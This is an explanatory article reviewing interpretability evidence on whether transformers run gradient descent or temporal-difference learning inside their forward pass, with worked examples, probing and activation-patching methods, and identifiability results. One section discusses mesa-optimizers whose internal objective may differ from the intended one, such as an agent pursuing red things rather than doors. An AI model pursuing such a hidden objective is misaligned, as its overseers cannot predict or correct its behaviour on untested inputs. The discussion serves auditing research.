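# Do Transformers Run Learning and Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms Inside Their Forward Pass? The Interpretability Evidence

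## What does it mean for a transformer to run a learning algorithm while its weights stay fixed?

Current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. The predictions depend on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that developers adjust during training and usually leave fixed afterwards. A model can still get better at a task without any change to its weights. If a user puts a few solved examples of a new task into the prompt, the model more often answers the next case correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning.

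*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction in the prompt, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The paper left open whether such gains come from learning a task on the spot or only from recognising one the model had already met in training.

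The recognition story is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the web. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic, with no text. Each prompt used 20 hidden numbers, drawn afresh at random. Each example gave 20 random inputs and one output, which was the sum of the inputs after each was multiplied by its own hidden number. The model had to predict the output for a new set of inputs. Twenty examples are enough to solve for the hidden numbers exactly. On a scale where always answering zero scores about 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

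Memory cannot account for this. The model was trained on 32 million sets of hidden numbers, and an answer based on the best of them would have an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 sets, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5, did about as well. So some computation in the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output, with its weights fixed) extracts the rule from the examples.

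In a weak sense, this already makes the network a learning algorithm, because it turns examples into good predictions on cases it has not seen. Many researchers also make the stronger, contested claim that the computation is a known algorithm, such as gradient descent, and that the algorithm's intermediate results appear one after another inside the network.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in the regression experiments a token may hold an input, an output or both. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and usually a multilayer perceptron, a small network that acts on each token separately.

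Most interpretability work now describes this architecture the way Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from a token's vector and adds its output back in. They call the running sum the residual stream. Layers have no other channel between them, so if one layer computes an estimate and a later layer improves on it, the estimate has to pass through the residual stream. Researchers can therefore look there for the steps of an algorithm.

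Within an attention block, the network multiplies each token's vector $e_i$ by three weight matrices to get a key $k_i$, a query $q_i$ and a value $v_i$ (a vector, unrelated to the "value" of reinforcement learning below). The match between token $j$'s query and token $i$'s key sets how much of $v_i$ flows to token $j$:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j)}$$

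Here $P$ is a further weight matrix. A block usually has several such units, called heads, whose outputs add up. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which makes the coefficients $a_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so that $a_{ij} = k_i^\top q_j$ and the update becomes

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

Most of the proofs in this field concern linear attention, because it uses only sums and products, which are easy to match to the formulas of a learning algorithm. Standard transformers use softmax attention, so a result about linear attention does not necessarily apply to them.

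Both formulas show how a network with fixed weights can treat each prompt differently. The matrices stay the same, but the network computes the coefficients $a_{ij}$ from the tokens in each prompt. Prompts with different examples therefore lead to different functions from the last input to the prediction.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Two processes on different time scales can be called learning here. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights. The inner loop takes place within one prompt, and Brown and colleagues named it "in-context learning". In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the outer loop took 500,000 steps to set 9.5 million weights, while the inner loop was a single forward pass over a few dozen examples.

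Developers train nearly all these networks by some form of gradient descent, but the inner loop need not be gradient descent too. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, points out that the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate, update rule and built-in biases from the outer one. The inner algorithm also stores its results outside the weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that trained transformers fit a small model to each sequence, and that this model's parameters exist only in the network's activations, the temporary numbers that a forward pass produces. The process starts over with each new prompt.

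### Gradient descent on two points

Gradient descent is a method for making an error small by repeated small corrections. Take two data points, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and a model that predicts $y = wx$ with a single adjustable number $w$. The usual measure of error is the least-squares loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of points, here 2. The gradient is the slope of this loss as $w$ varies, and one step of gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope by an amount that the step size $\eta$ controls:

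$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

For the two points, the slope is $2.5\,(w - 2)$. With a step size of 0.2, each step halves the distance between $w$ and 2, the value that fits both points exactly.

| Steps taken | Weight $w$ | Loss | Prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.3125 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.078 | 5.25 |
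| no limit | 2 | 0 | 6 |

In ordinary machine learning, $w$ would be a weight of the network, and a program would overwrite it at every step. In the in-context version, the two points are tokens in the prompt, the input 3 is the last token, and the network's weights stay fixed. A transformer runs gradient descent on this prompt if its successive layers compute the numbers 3, 4.5 and 5.25, or something equivalent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one layer of linear attention can compute exactly one such step.

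Other procedures solve the same problem. The least-squares formula gives $w = 2$ without intermediate guesses and predicts 6. If the network output 5.25, that would be some reason to suspect it was running three steps of gradient descent. But after ten steps gradient descent predicts 5.994, and a small error in the network's arithmetic would hide the difference from 6.

### Reinforcement learning and the TD error

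In the two-point problem every example comes with its correct answer. Reinforcement learning deals with a learner, called the agent, that receives only rewards for what it does. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a rule that assigns rewards. A policy $\pi$ is a way of acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

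$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right].$$

The discount $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets how fast the weight on future rewards falls.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates values without waiting to see how everything turns out. Suppose the agent moves from state $S$ to state $S'$ and receives reward $R$. If $\hat v$ stands for its current estimates, the TD error is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value it had expected before:

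$$\delta = R + \gamma\,\hat v(S') - \hat v(S).$$

The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to its estimate for $S$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the estimates are 2 for $S$ and 3 for $S'$, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The TD error is $1 + 2.7 - 2 = 1.7$, and the estimate for $S$ rises from 2 to 2.17. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the update uses another estimate (the 3) in place of an observed outcome. When the estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\hat v(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, the rule becomes $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(S)$.

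This update differs from gradient descent on the squared TD error, though the two look similar. In the regression example, the targets 2 and 4 are data and stay fixed as $w$ changes. The TD target, $R + \gamma\,\hat v(S')$, contains the learner's own estimate, so it shifts whenever $w$ does. Gradient descent would take that dependence into account. TD ignores it and follows only the part of the gradient that runs through $\hat v(S)$, which is why textbooks call it a semi-gradient method. In the example just given, with a separate estimate for each state, gradient descent on half the squared error would raise the estimate for $S$ to 2.17 and also lower the estimate for $S'$ from 3 to 2.847, whereas TD leaves the estimate for $S'$ at 3. A proof that transformers can perform gradient descent therefore doesn't establish that they can perform TD, as Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) stress in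 *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

In-context reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in the inner loop. The prompt holds states, actions and rewards, and the model's choices or value estimates improve as the record grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, distinguishes it from ordinary online reinforcement learning, which may change the weights after each new experience, by the fact that its weights stay fixed at test time. Wang and colleagues give a clear example with value estimates. They ran one 15-layer transformer with the same weights on 300 randomly generated tasks, and its average error fell as the prompt lengthened.

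*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) argues that any adjustment must come from the forward pass because the weights do not change. That is true, but it establishes only where the computation happens, not whether it is TD or any other named algorithm. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rightly treats it as a hypothesis that the forward pass runs a "known or unknown" reinforcement-learning algorithm.

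### Mesa-optimizers, and why the algorithm matters

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process at run time, searching for outputs, plans or the like that score high on an objective represented inside it. They called the training process that produces the model the base optimizer. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below" and was chosen as a counterpart to "meta".

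By their definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal procedure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but optimizes nothing. So this is a question for interpretability, the study of what networks compute inside. Both papers by von Oswald's group apply the term to toy models, which are small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. The objective there is squared error on the data in the prompt, which is very different from the goals of an agent with its own plans.

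Two algorithms can produce the same outputs on every prompt in a test and different outputs elsewhere. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes where all the doors are red may be heading for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in those mazes can't show which. An auditor who knew which algorithm a model runs could better predict its behaviour on untested prompts.

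### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The sentence "transformers run gradient descent in context" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that some setting of the transformer's weights implements the algorithm. A mathematician can prove this with a weight construction, which involves writing down the weights and showing that the forward pass reproduces the algorithm's steps. The 2023 construction did this for gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues did it for TD. Such a proof shows that the architecture can express the algorithm, but it can express many others too. Wang and colleagues also wrote down weights for several rival methods of value estimation, so the existence of one construction is weak evidence about what any given model does.

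A stronger reading is that training arrives at such weights without a human setting them, which researchers call emergence. The paper on regression by von Oswald and colleagues separates the two readings in its section titles, one on what linear attention "can" emulate and the next on what trained transformers "do". *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise separates the question of how weights could enable the behaviour from the question of why training would produce them. Wang and colleagues object that an earlier construction for reinforcement learning, by Lin and colleagues (2023), is overly complicated and that nothing suggests training would ever find it. How much a resemblance to a learning algorithm reveals also depends on the training task. If a model learns to imitate the records of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, it is not very surprising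 that its forward pass resembles that algorithm. The resemblance is more informative when training rewarded only good predictions or good results.

The most ambitious reading, and the one with the least evidence, is that a pretrained language model (a large transformer trained on natural text, like those companies deploy) uses such weights when it learns from a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis in their regression paper, and expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Their follow-up came closer to language models by training on next-token prediction, but still used synthetic sequences. Other work casts doubt on this reading. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which in-context learning by language models did not resemble standard learning algorithms.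 *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) considers language models whose prompts contain their earlier attempts and the rewards as plain text, and argues that they do something closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

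## What evidence could show that a model runs one algorithm and not another?

To show that a trained transformer runs gradient descent, evidence must favour that explanation over others, such as that the network finds the least-squares answer by a direct formula. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term, and call an explanation of a network identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative under consideration.

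Comparing outputs is easy but provides only weak evidence. Changing numbers inside the network and watching the effect provides stronger evidence, though it takes more work. Comparing weights is nearly conclusive in a small network but hardly possible in a large one.

### Matching outputs

The simplest test is to give the model and the candidate algorithm the same prompts and compare their predictions. A clear mismatch is evidence against the candidate, but a match doesn't rule out other algorithms that make the same predictions on those prompts.

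The points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ show how easily this happens. With a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.2, gradient descent reaches the best weight at once: the slope at $w = 0$ is $-5$, so one step moves $w$ to $0.4 \times 5 = 2$, which is exactly the least-squares answer. The agreement doesn't depend on the outputs in the prompt. Compare one step from zero with the least-squares formula:

$$w_{\text{step}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad w_{\text{LS}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_{\text{step}} = \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2\right) w_{\text{LS}}.$$

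For inputs 1 and 2, the mean square is 2.5, and $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$, so a researcher could test thousands of prompts with these inputs and never tell the two algorithms apart.

Doubling every number gives the points $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$. The rule is still $y = 2x$, and least squares still gives a slope of 2. But the mean square of the inputs is now 10, so the same gradient step gives a slope of $0.4 \times 10 \times 2 = 8$. For an input of 3, least squares predicts 6 and the gradient step predicts 24. This is a test under distribution shift, meaning that the test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts. It is far more informative than testing on another thousand familiar prompts. A later section reports how trained transformers perform on such tests.

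Distribution shift also has limits as evidence. A network may run an algorithm accurately over the range of numbers in its training data but fail outside it. Such a failure would narrow the claim without refuting it. A defender of gradient descent can also adjust the hypothesis. If the step size can vary with the prompt and equals one divided by the mean square of the inputs, a single step from zero gives the least-squares answer for every data set of this one-weight kind. The two procedures then compute the same function, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them, and any difference must lie in how the network gets from input to output.

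### Matching weights

If researchers know a set of weights that implements an algorithm, they can compare it with the weights that training produced. A match is strong evidence that the model runs that algorithm, because the weights determine what the network does on every prompt, including untested ones.

Comparing a trained network's weights with those of a construction has to allow for different weights that do the same thing. In linear attention, with key matrix $W_K$ and query matrix $W_Q$, the coefficient between two tokens is $e_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, e_j$. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves this coefficient unchanged, so the comparison should use the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. Even then, a mismatch proves little, because the network may implement the same algorithm differently from the construction. The method also needs a network small and simple enough to resemble a construction,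 unlike a pretrained language model, whose billions of weights serve many purposes at once.

### Reading intermediate quantities

Researchers can look for an algorithm's intermediate results in the residual stream with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Suppose the quantity is the estimate of $w$ after one step of gradient descent. The researchers run the network on many prompts and record the residual-stream vector $h$ after some layer. They compute the estimate for each prompt separately, using ordinary code. They then fit a vector $a$ and a constant $b$ so that $a^\top h + b$ approximates this estimate, and check the fit on held-out prompts.

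When a probe accurately recovers an estimate from the residual stream, this shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Naseem (2026) stresses this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of the field's methods. The residual stream may also still carry the raw examples, and a large enough probe could calculate the estimate from them by itself.

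Simple probes can also mislead if the prompts are too alike. If every prompt uses inputs 1 and 2 and the step size is 0.2, the estimate after one step of gradient descent is always half the least-squares answer. A probe would then recover the one-step estimate even from a network that computes the least-squares answer directly, because it only has to halve that answer. Probe results are therefore stronger evidence when the prompts vary enough to distinguish the candidate quantities, and when the same probe does badly on an untrained network.

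A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a target quantity in advance. It is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ are the same for all inputs. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the coefficients $f_i$, so most coefficients are zero on any one input. Researchers use this method because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, in overlapping patterns that are hard to read one neuron at a time. They can search the features for one that tracks, for example, the TD error. With thousands of features, some will correlate with almost anything, so the match has to appear in new data too, and even then it is only a correlation, like a probe result.

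### Changing intermediate quantities

Researchers test whether a network uses a quantity by interfering with it. The crudest method is ablation, which removes or zeroes an internal component to see what depends on it. The result can depend heavily on what replaces the component's original value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz overwrote the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the neurons held nearly the same values on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but they apparently carried no information about the particular city.

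An interchange intervention, or activation patching, overwrites a component with its value from another prompt. It is a much sharper test than zeroing because a candidate algorithm implies exactly what the new output should be. Suppose a two-layer network sees the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the input 3, and its estimate of $w$ is 1 after the first layer and 1.5 after the second. Gradient descent with step size 0.2 would give these estimates. So would a shortcut in which the second layer ignores the examples and multiplies the first estimate by 1.5. As long as the example inputs are 1 and 2, both algorithms give the same output and the same two estimates, so probes can't distinguish them.

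We then run the network on a second prompt, with points $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$, where its first-layer estimate is 1.5. We copy that estimate into the run on the original prompt and run the second layer.

| | Gradient descent | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run: estimates after layers 1 and 2 | 1, then 1.5 | 1, then 1.5 |
| Normal run: prediction for input 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| After the swap: estimates after layers 1 and 2 | 1.5, then 1.75 | 1.5, then 2.25 |
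| After the swap: prediction for input 3 | 5.25 | 6.75 |

Gradient descent goes back to the original examples and halves the remaining distance to 2. The shortcut scales up whatever it receives.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. The swap in the example also addresses the other two, since it gives the network an estimate that is wrong for the current prompt, and the output changes accordingly.

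Researchers generalise this into a test of causal alignment between a network and a whole algorithm. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and assign each variable a place in the network. A single neuron is rarely the right place. Geiger and his co-authors discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers found no alignment with sets of individual neurons in that network, but found one after rotating the activation space. The test therefore usually includes an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the activations $h$ in new coordinates. To swap variable $Z$, researchers compute $\phi(h)$ for two prompts, copy the coordinates assigned to $Z$ from one to the other, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after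 which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes this accuracy high, so it trains the map to produce the effect that researchers are testing for.

### How many explanations can pass the same tests?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations by brute force. They trained multilayer perceptrons with two inputs, two hidden layers of two to five neurons each, and one output for each logic gate the network had to compute. The inputs were zeros and ones with random noise added. Once a network had learned its gates almost perfectly, they asked which sequence of simpler gates it was using, and where in the network.

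The researchers searched in two directions. First, they started from the network and listed its circuits, the sub-networks that connect the inputs to the output. They kept the circuits that still computed the target logic gate perfectly with everything else deleted, and looked for ways to read every neuron in each one as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Then they started from the algorithm and listed formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" that compute the target gate. For these, they searched for sets of neurons where interchange interventions had the predicted effect every time.

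The worked example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute it, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". For a single network with three neurons in each hidden layer, no explanation of how it computed XOR was unique.

| What could have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly |
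| The interpretation of a circuit | On average about 536 consistent readings per circuit |
| The causally aligned algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested aligned perfectly |
| The place of the algorithm in the network | 159 perfect placements over the two algorithms, with several for each |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the denser circuits.

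The large number of valid explanations probably comes partly from the task. Apart from the noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when one network had to learn up to four gates at once, though it then levelled off. A regression prompt with 20 random inputs per example constrains an explanation far more. But richer data doesn't remove the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

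If two different algorithms both pass the tests, we still don't know which one the network runs. Finding one algorithm in several places is less serious, because it may only mean that the network has redundant copies. Work on pretrained language models mostly concerns this milder problem. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits differed in structure, but parts specific to one circuit also helped on the inputs used to find the others, and swapping internal activations showed no reliable difference in what the circuits computed. The same procedure did detect two mechanisms in small transformers that had two, so the negative result isn't just due to an inability to detect differences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines the consequences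 of such ambiguity when someone files an explanation with a regulator, reports instead that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

Yavuz found redundancy within a single group of neurons. The models answered questions that need two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first half of the question could shift the answer from Paris to France. The full group tipped the model's preference this way in 28 cases, and in 17 of them it contained two subsets with no neuron in common that would each have done so alone. The models were small, with under two billion weights, but the result shows that we learn little from finding that a particular group of neurons is sufficient.

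Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. For those who do want a unique explanation, they doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They recommend stricter causal criteria that account for the whole network, including a causal reason for whatever the explanation leaves out. They also recommend checking each explanation against several criteria at once. They accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different basic quantities but predict the same results. Their experiments used toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should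 show why.

The pragmatic answer works for some purposes, but it fits less well with the claim that transformers run gradient descent, which is about the algorithm itself. If we name the algorithm to predict behaviour on untested prompts, two algorithms that both align with the model but give different outputs on those prompts can't both predict it correctly.

### When causal alignment becomes trivial

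Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. Their other assumptions are mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve enough information to recover the input. For each possible output, every layer must also allow some activation vector that leads to it. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

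Roughly, this is because a layer that preserves the whole input lets a sufficiently complicated map compute the algorithm's variable from scratch. After a swap, the map can write in whatever activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts. Because the map is then doing the computing, the test provides no evidence about what the network computes.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With a neural network as the map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. A linear map gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the model's progress during training, but the researchers admit they have no principled argument for preferring it. They note that the older debate over how large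 a probe may be ran into the same problem and was never settled.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but distinguish implementation from explanation. They say the network does implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map gives full control over its behaviour. But few such claims explain much. A good explanation should predict what the system does on untested inputs, which requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something native to the network. The experiments with names support this standard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on names that hadn't appeared in its training, its accuracy was low, so it had not found the rule by which the model handles names.

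Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but a linear map can still give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step in how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A rotation alone didn't find it, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates did, and swaps along the resulting direction changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet deleting both coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifts the answer by ten. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model normally ignores these coordinates, but an interchange result is weaker evidence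 without a deletion test.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an illusion here. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can succeed through directions that are dormant in normal operation, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't wrong in itself. Makelov's stricter view seems right for deciding which algorithm a model runs, because a pathway that is idle in normal runs can't be how the model normally gets its answers.

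For transformers that learn from their prompts, this leaves a short list of tests:

- **Outputs:** does the candidate algorithm match the model's predictions better than named rivals do on the same prompts?
- **Distribution shift:** does the match survive on prompts chosen so that the rivals disagree, such as prompts with larger inputs?
- **Weights:** in a small model, do the trained weights agree with a weight construction, allowing for changes that leave the function the same?
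- **Reading:** can a simple probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature recover a quantity that the rivals don't compute, and does it do worse on an untrained network?
- **Changing:** does swapping that quantity between prompts alter the output by the predicted amount, on prompts that played no part in finding it, and does removing it harm the model?

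## Do transformers trained on regression problems carry out gradient descent?

The answer is close to yes for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Researchers have written down weights that perform one step of gradient descent, training produces nearly the same weights, and two groups have proved that no other weights would give the layer a lower loss. The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Models with several layers do better than plain gradient descent, so researchers describe them with modified versions of it. For standard transformers with softmax attention, the evidence is mostly matching outputs and probe results.

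### How one layer of attention takes one gradient step

A gradient step normally changes the model and leaves the data alone. The construction in the regression paper by von Oswald and colleagues does the reverse. Suppose a step changes the model's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. The new error on example $i$ is

$$(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the old model's error on an altered target. An algorithm can therefore keep $W$ fixed and subtract the step's effect on the prediction from each target. This suits a transformer, which can change its token vectors during a forward pass but not its weights.

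Each token holds an input and its target, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The last token, called the query, holds the test input and a zero. If the model starts from $W = 0$ and there are $N$ examples, the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the target, so the match between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the product $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix deletes the input and keeps the target with its sign reversed. With these matrices, the formula for linear attention leaves every input as it was and changes every target to

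$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j).$$

One gradient step from $W = 0$ gives $\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, so the layer subtracts exactly $\Delta W x_j$ from each target. The query's target starts at zero and ends at $-\Delta W x_{\text{test}}$, the negative of the updated model's prediction. Multiplying by $-1$ at the end of the network gives the prediction.

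We can run the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ through this layer with a query input of 3 and a step size of 0.2. Here $\eta/N$ is 0.1, and the sum of $y_i x_i$ is $2 + 8 = 10$, so the layer subtracts $1 \times x_j$ from each target. The targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, and the query's entry becomes $-3$. In the second layer, the sum is $1 + 4 = 5$, so it subtracts $0.5 \times x_j$.

| | Target for input 1 | Target for input 2 | Query's entry | Prediction for input 3 |
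|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The predictions are the same as those of ordinary gradient descent on the same data. Every layer can use the same matrices, because a step from $w = 1$ on the original targets is the same as a step from zero on the residuals, meaning the targets minus the current predictions. The current estimate of $w$ appears only through the residuals and the query's entry, and no token stores $w$ itself, so a researcher probing for this algorithm should look for those two quantities first.

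The query must not supply keys or values. Supplying them would be harmless in the first layer, because the query's target is zero, but from the second layer on the target entry holds $-3$, and the network would use its own prediction as another data point.

The computation of a single layer can also fairly be described as kernel smoothing, which statisticians would not usually think of as optimization. The formula predicts a weighted sum of the targets, with more weight on targets whose inputs better match the test input. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that the smoothing view is too narrow because it fits only a single layer, whereas several layers together reduce a loss step by step.

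The construction also relies on tokens that already pair each input with its target. In most other experiments, as in language, inputs and targets are separate tokens. The paper proves that one attention layer can copy each target into the token of its input. To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a two-layer model on separate tokens. The model matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the model's performance jumped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive only to the next token, as expected if the layer were copying targets. The researchers could train this model only with softmax attention in the first layer.

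### What training finds in a single layer

To compare the construction with trained weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer model on prompts of ten noise-free examples. Each example had ten random inputs and one target, and every prompt used new hidden weights. The control was the construction with the step size that worked best on 10,000 tasks. Both had a loss of about 0.2. Least squares can recover ten hidden weights exactly from ten noise-free examples, so this loss shows that the trained layer was not computing the least-squares answer.

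Two models with equal losses can still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared predictions on 10,000 further tasks. They compared sensitivities too, which measure how much each prediction changes as the test input changes. Because the prediction is linear in the test input, the sensitivities are the weights that the layer has in effect learned from the prompt. These weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as those from gradient descent.

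The weights matched just as closely. After one rescaling, which leaves the layer's function unchanged, the trained matrices looked like those of the construction. The researchers then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both originals. Averaging two unrelated solutions would usually give a much higher loss.

The trained layer and the gradient step also matched outside the training distribution. When the researchers enlarged the inputs or the hidden weights beyond the training range, both got worse by the same amount. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. The loss soon diverged for both the layer and gradient descent, but when they scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps.

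This is strong evidence, and because the weights matched, probes and swaps would add little to it. The match depends on varied training tasks. Layers trained on a fixed set of 128 tasks did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on more than about 2,000 aligned almost perfectly.

### Why a gradient step is the best that one layer can do

One layer of linear attention has few algorithms to choose from, and this makes the result less surprising. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, worked out which one has the lowest expected loss. They assumed inputs and hidden weights from a standard normal distribution, which varies equally in all directions, and targets with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, any weights that minimise the training loss make the layer predict

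$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{test}},$$

which is one gradient step from zero. The step size $\eta$ is a fixed number that depends on the training distribution. (It absorbs the factor $1/n$ here, because they use the total error instead of the average.)

Their proof begins by rewriting the loss. Apart from a constant, it equals the average squared distance between the weights that the layer learns from the prompt and those of ridge regression,

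$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

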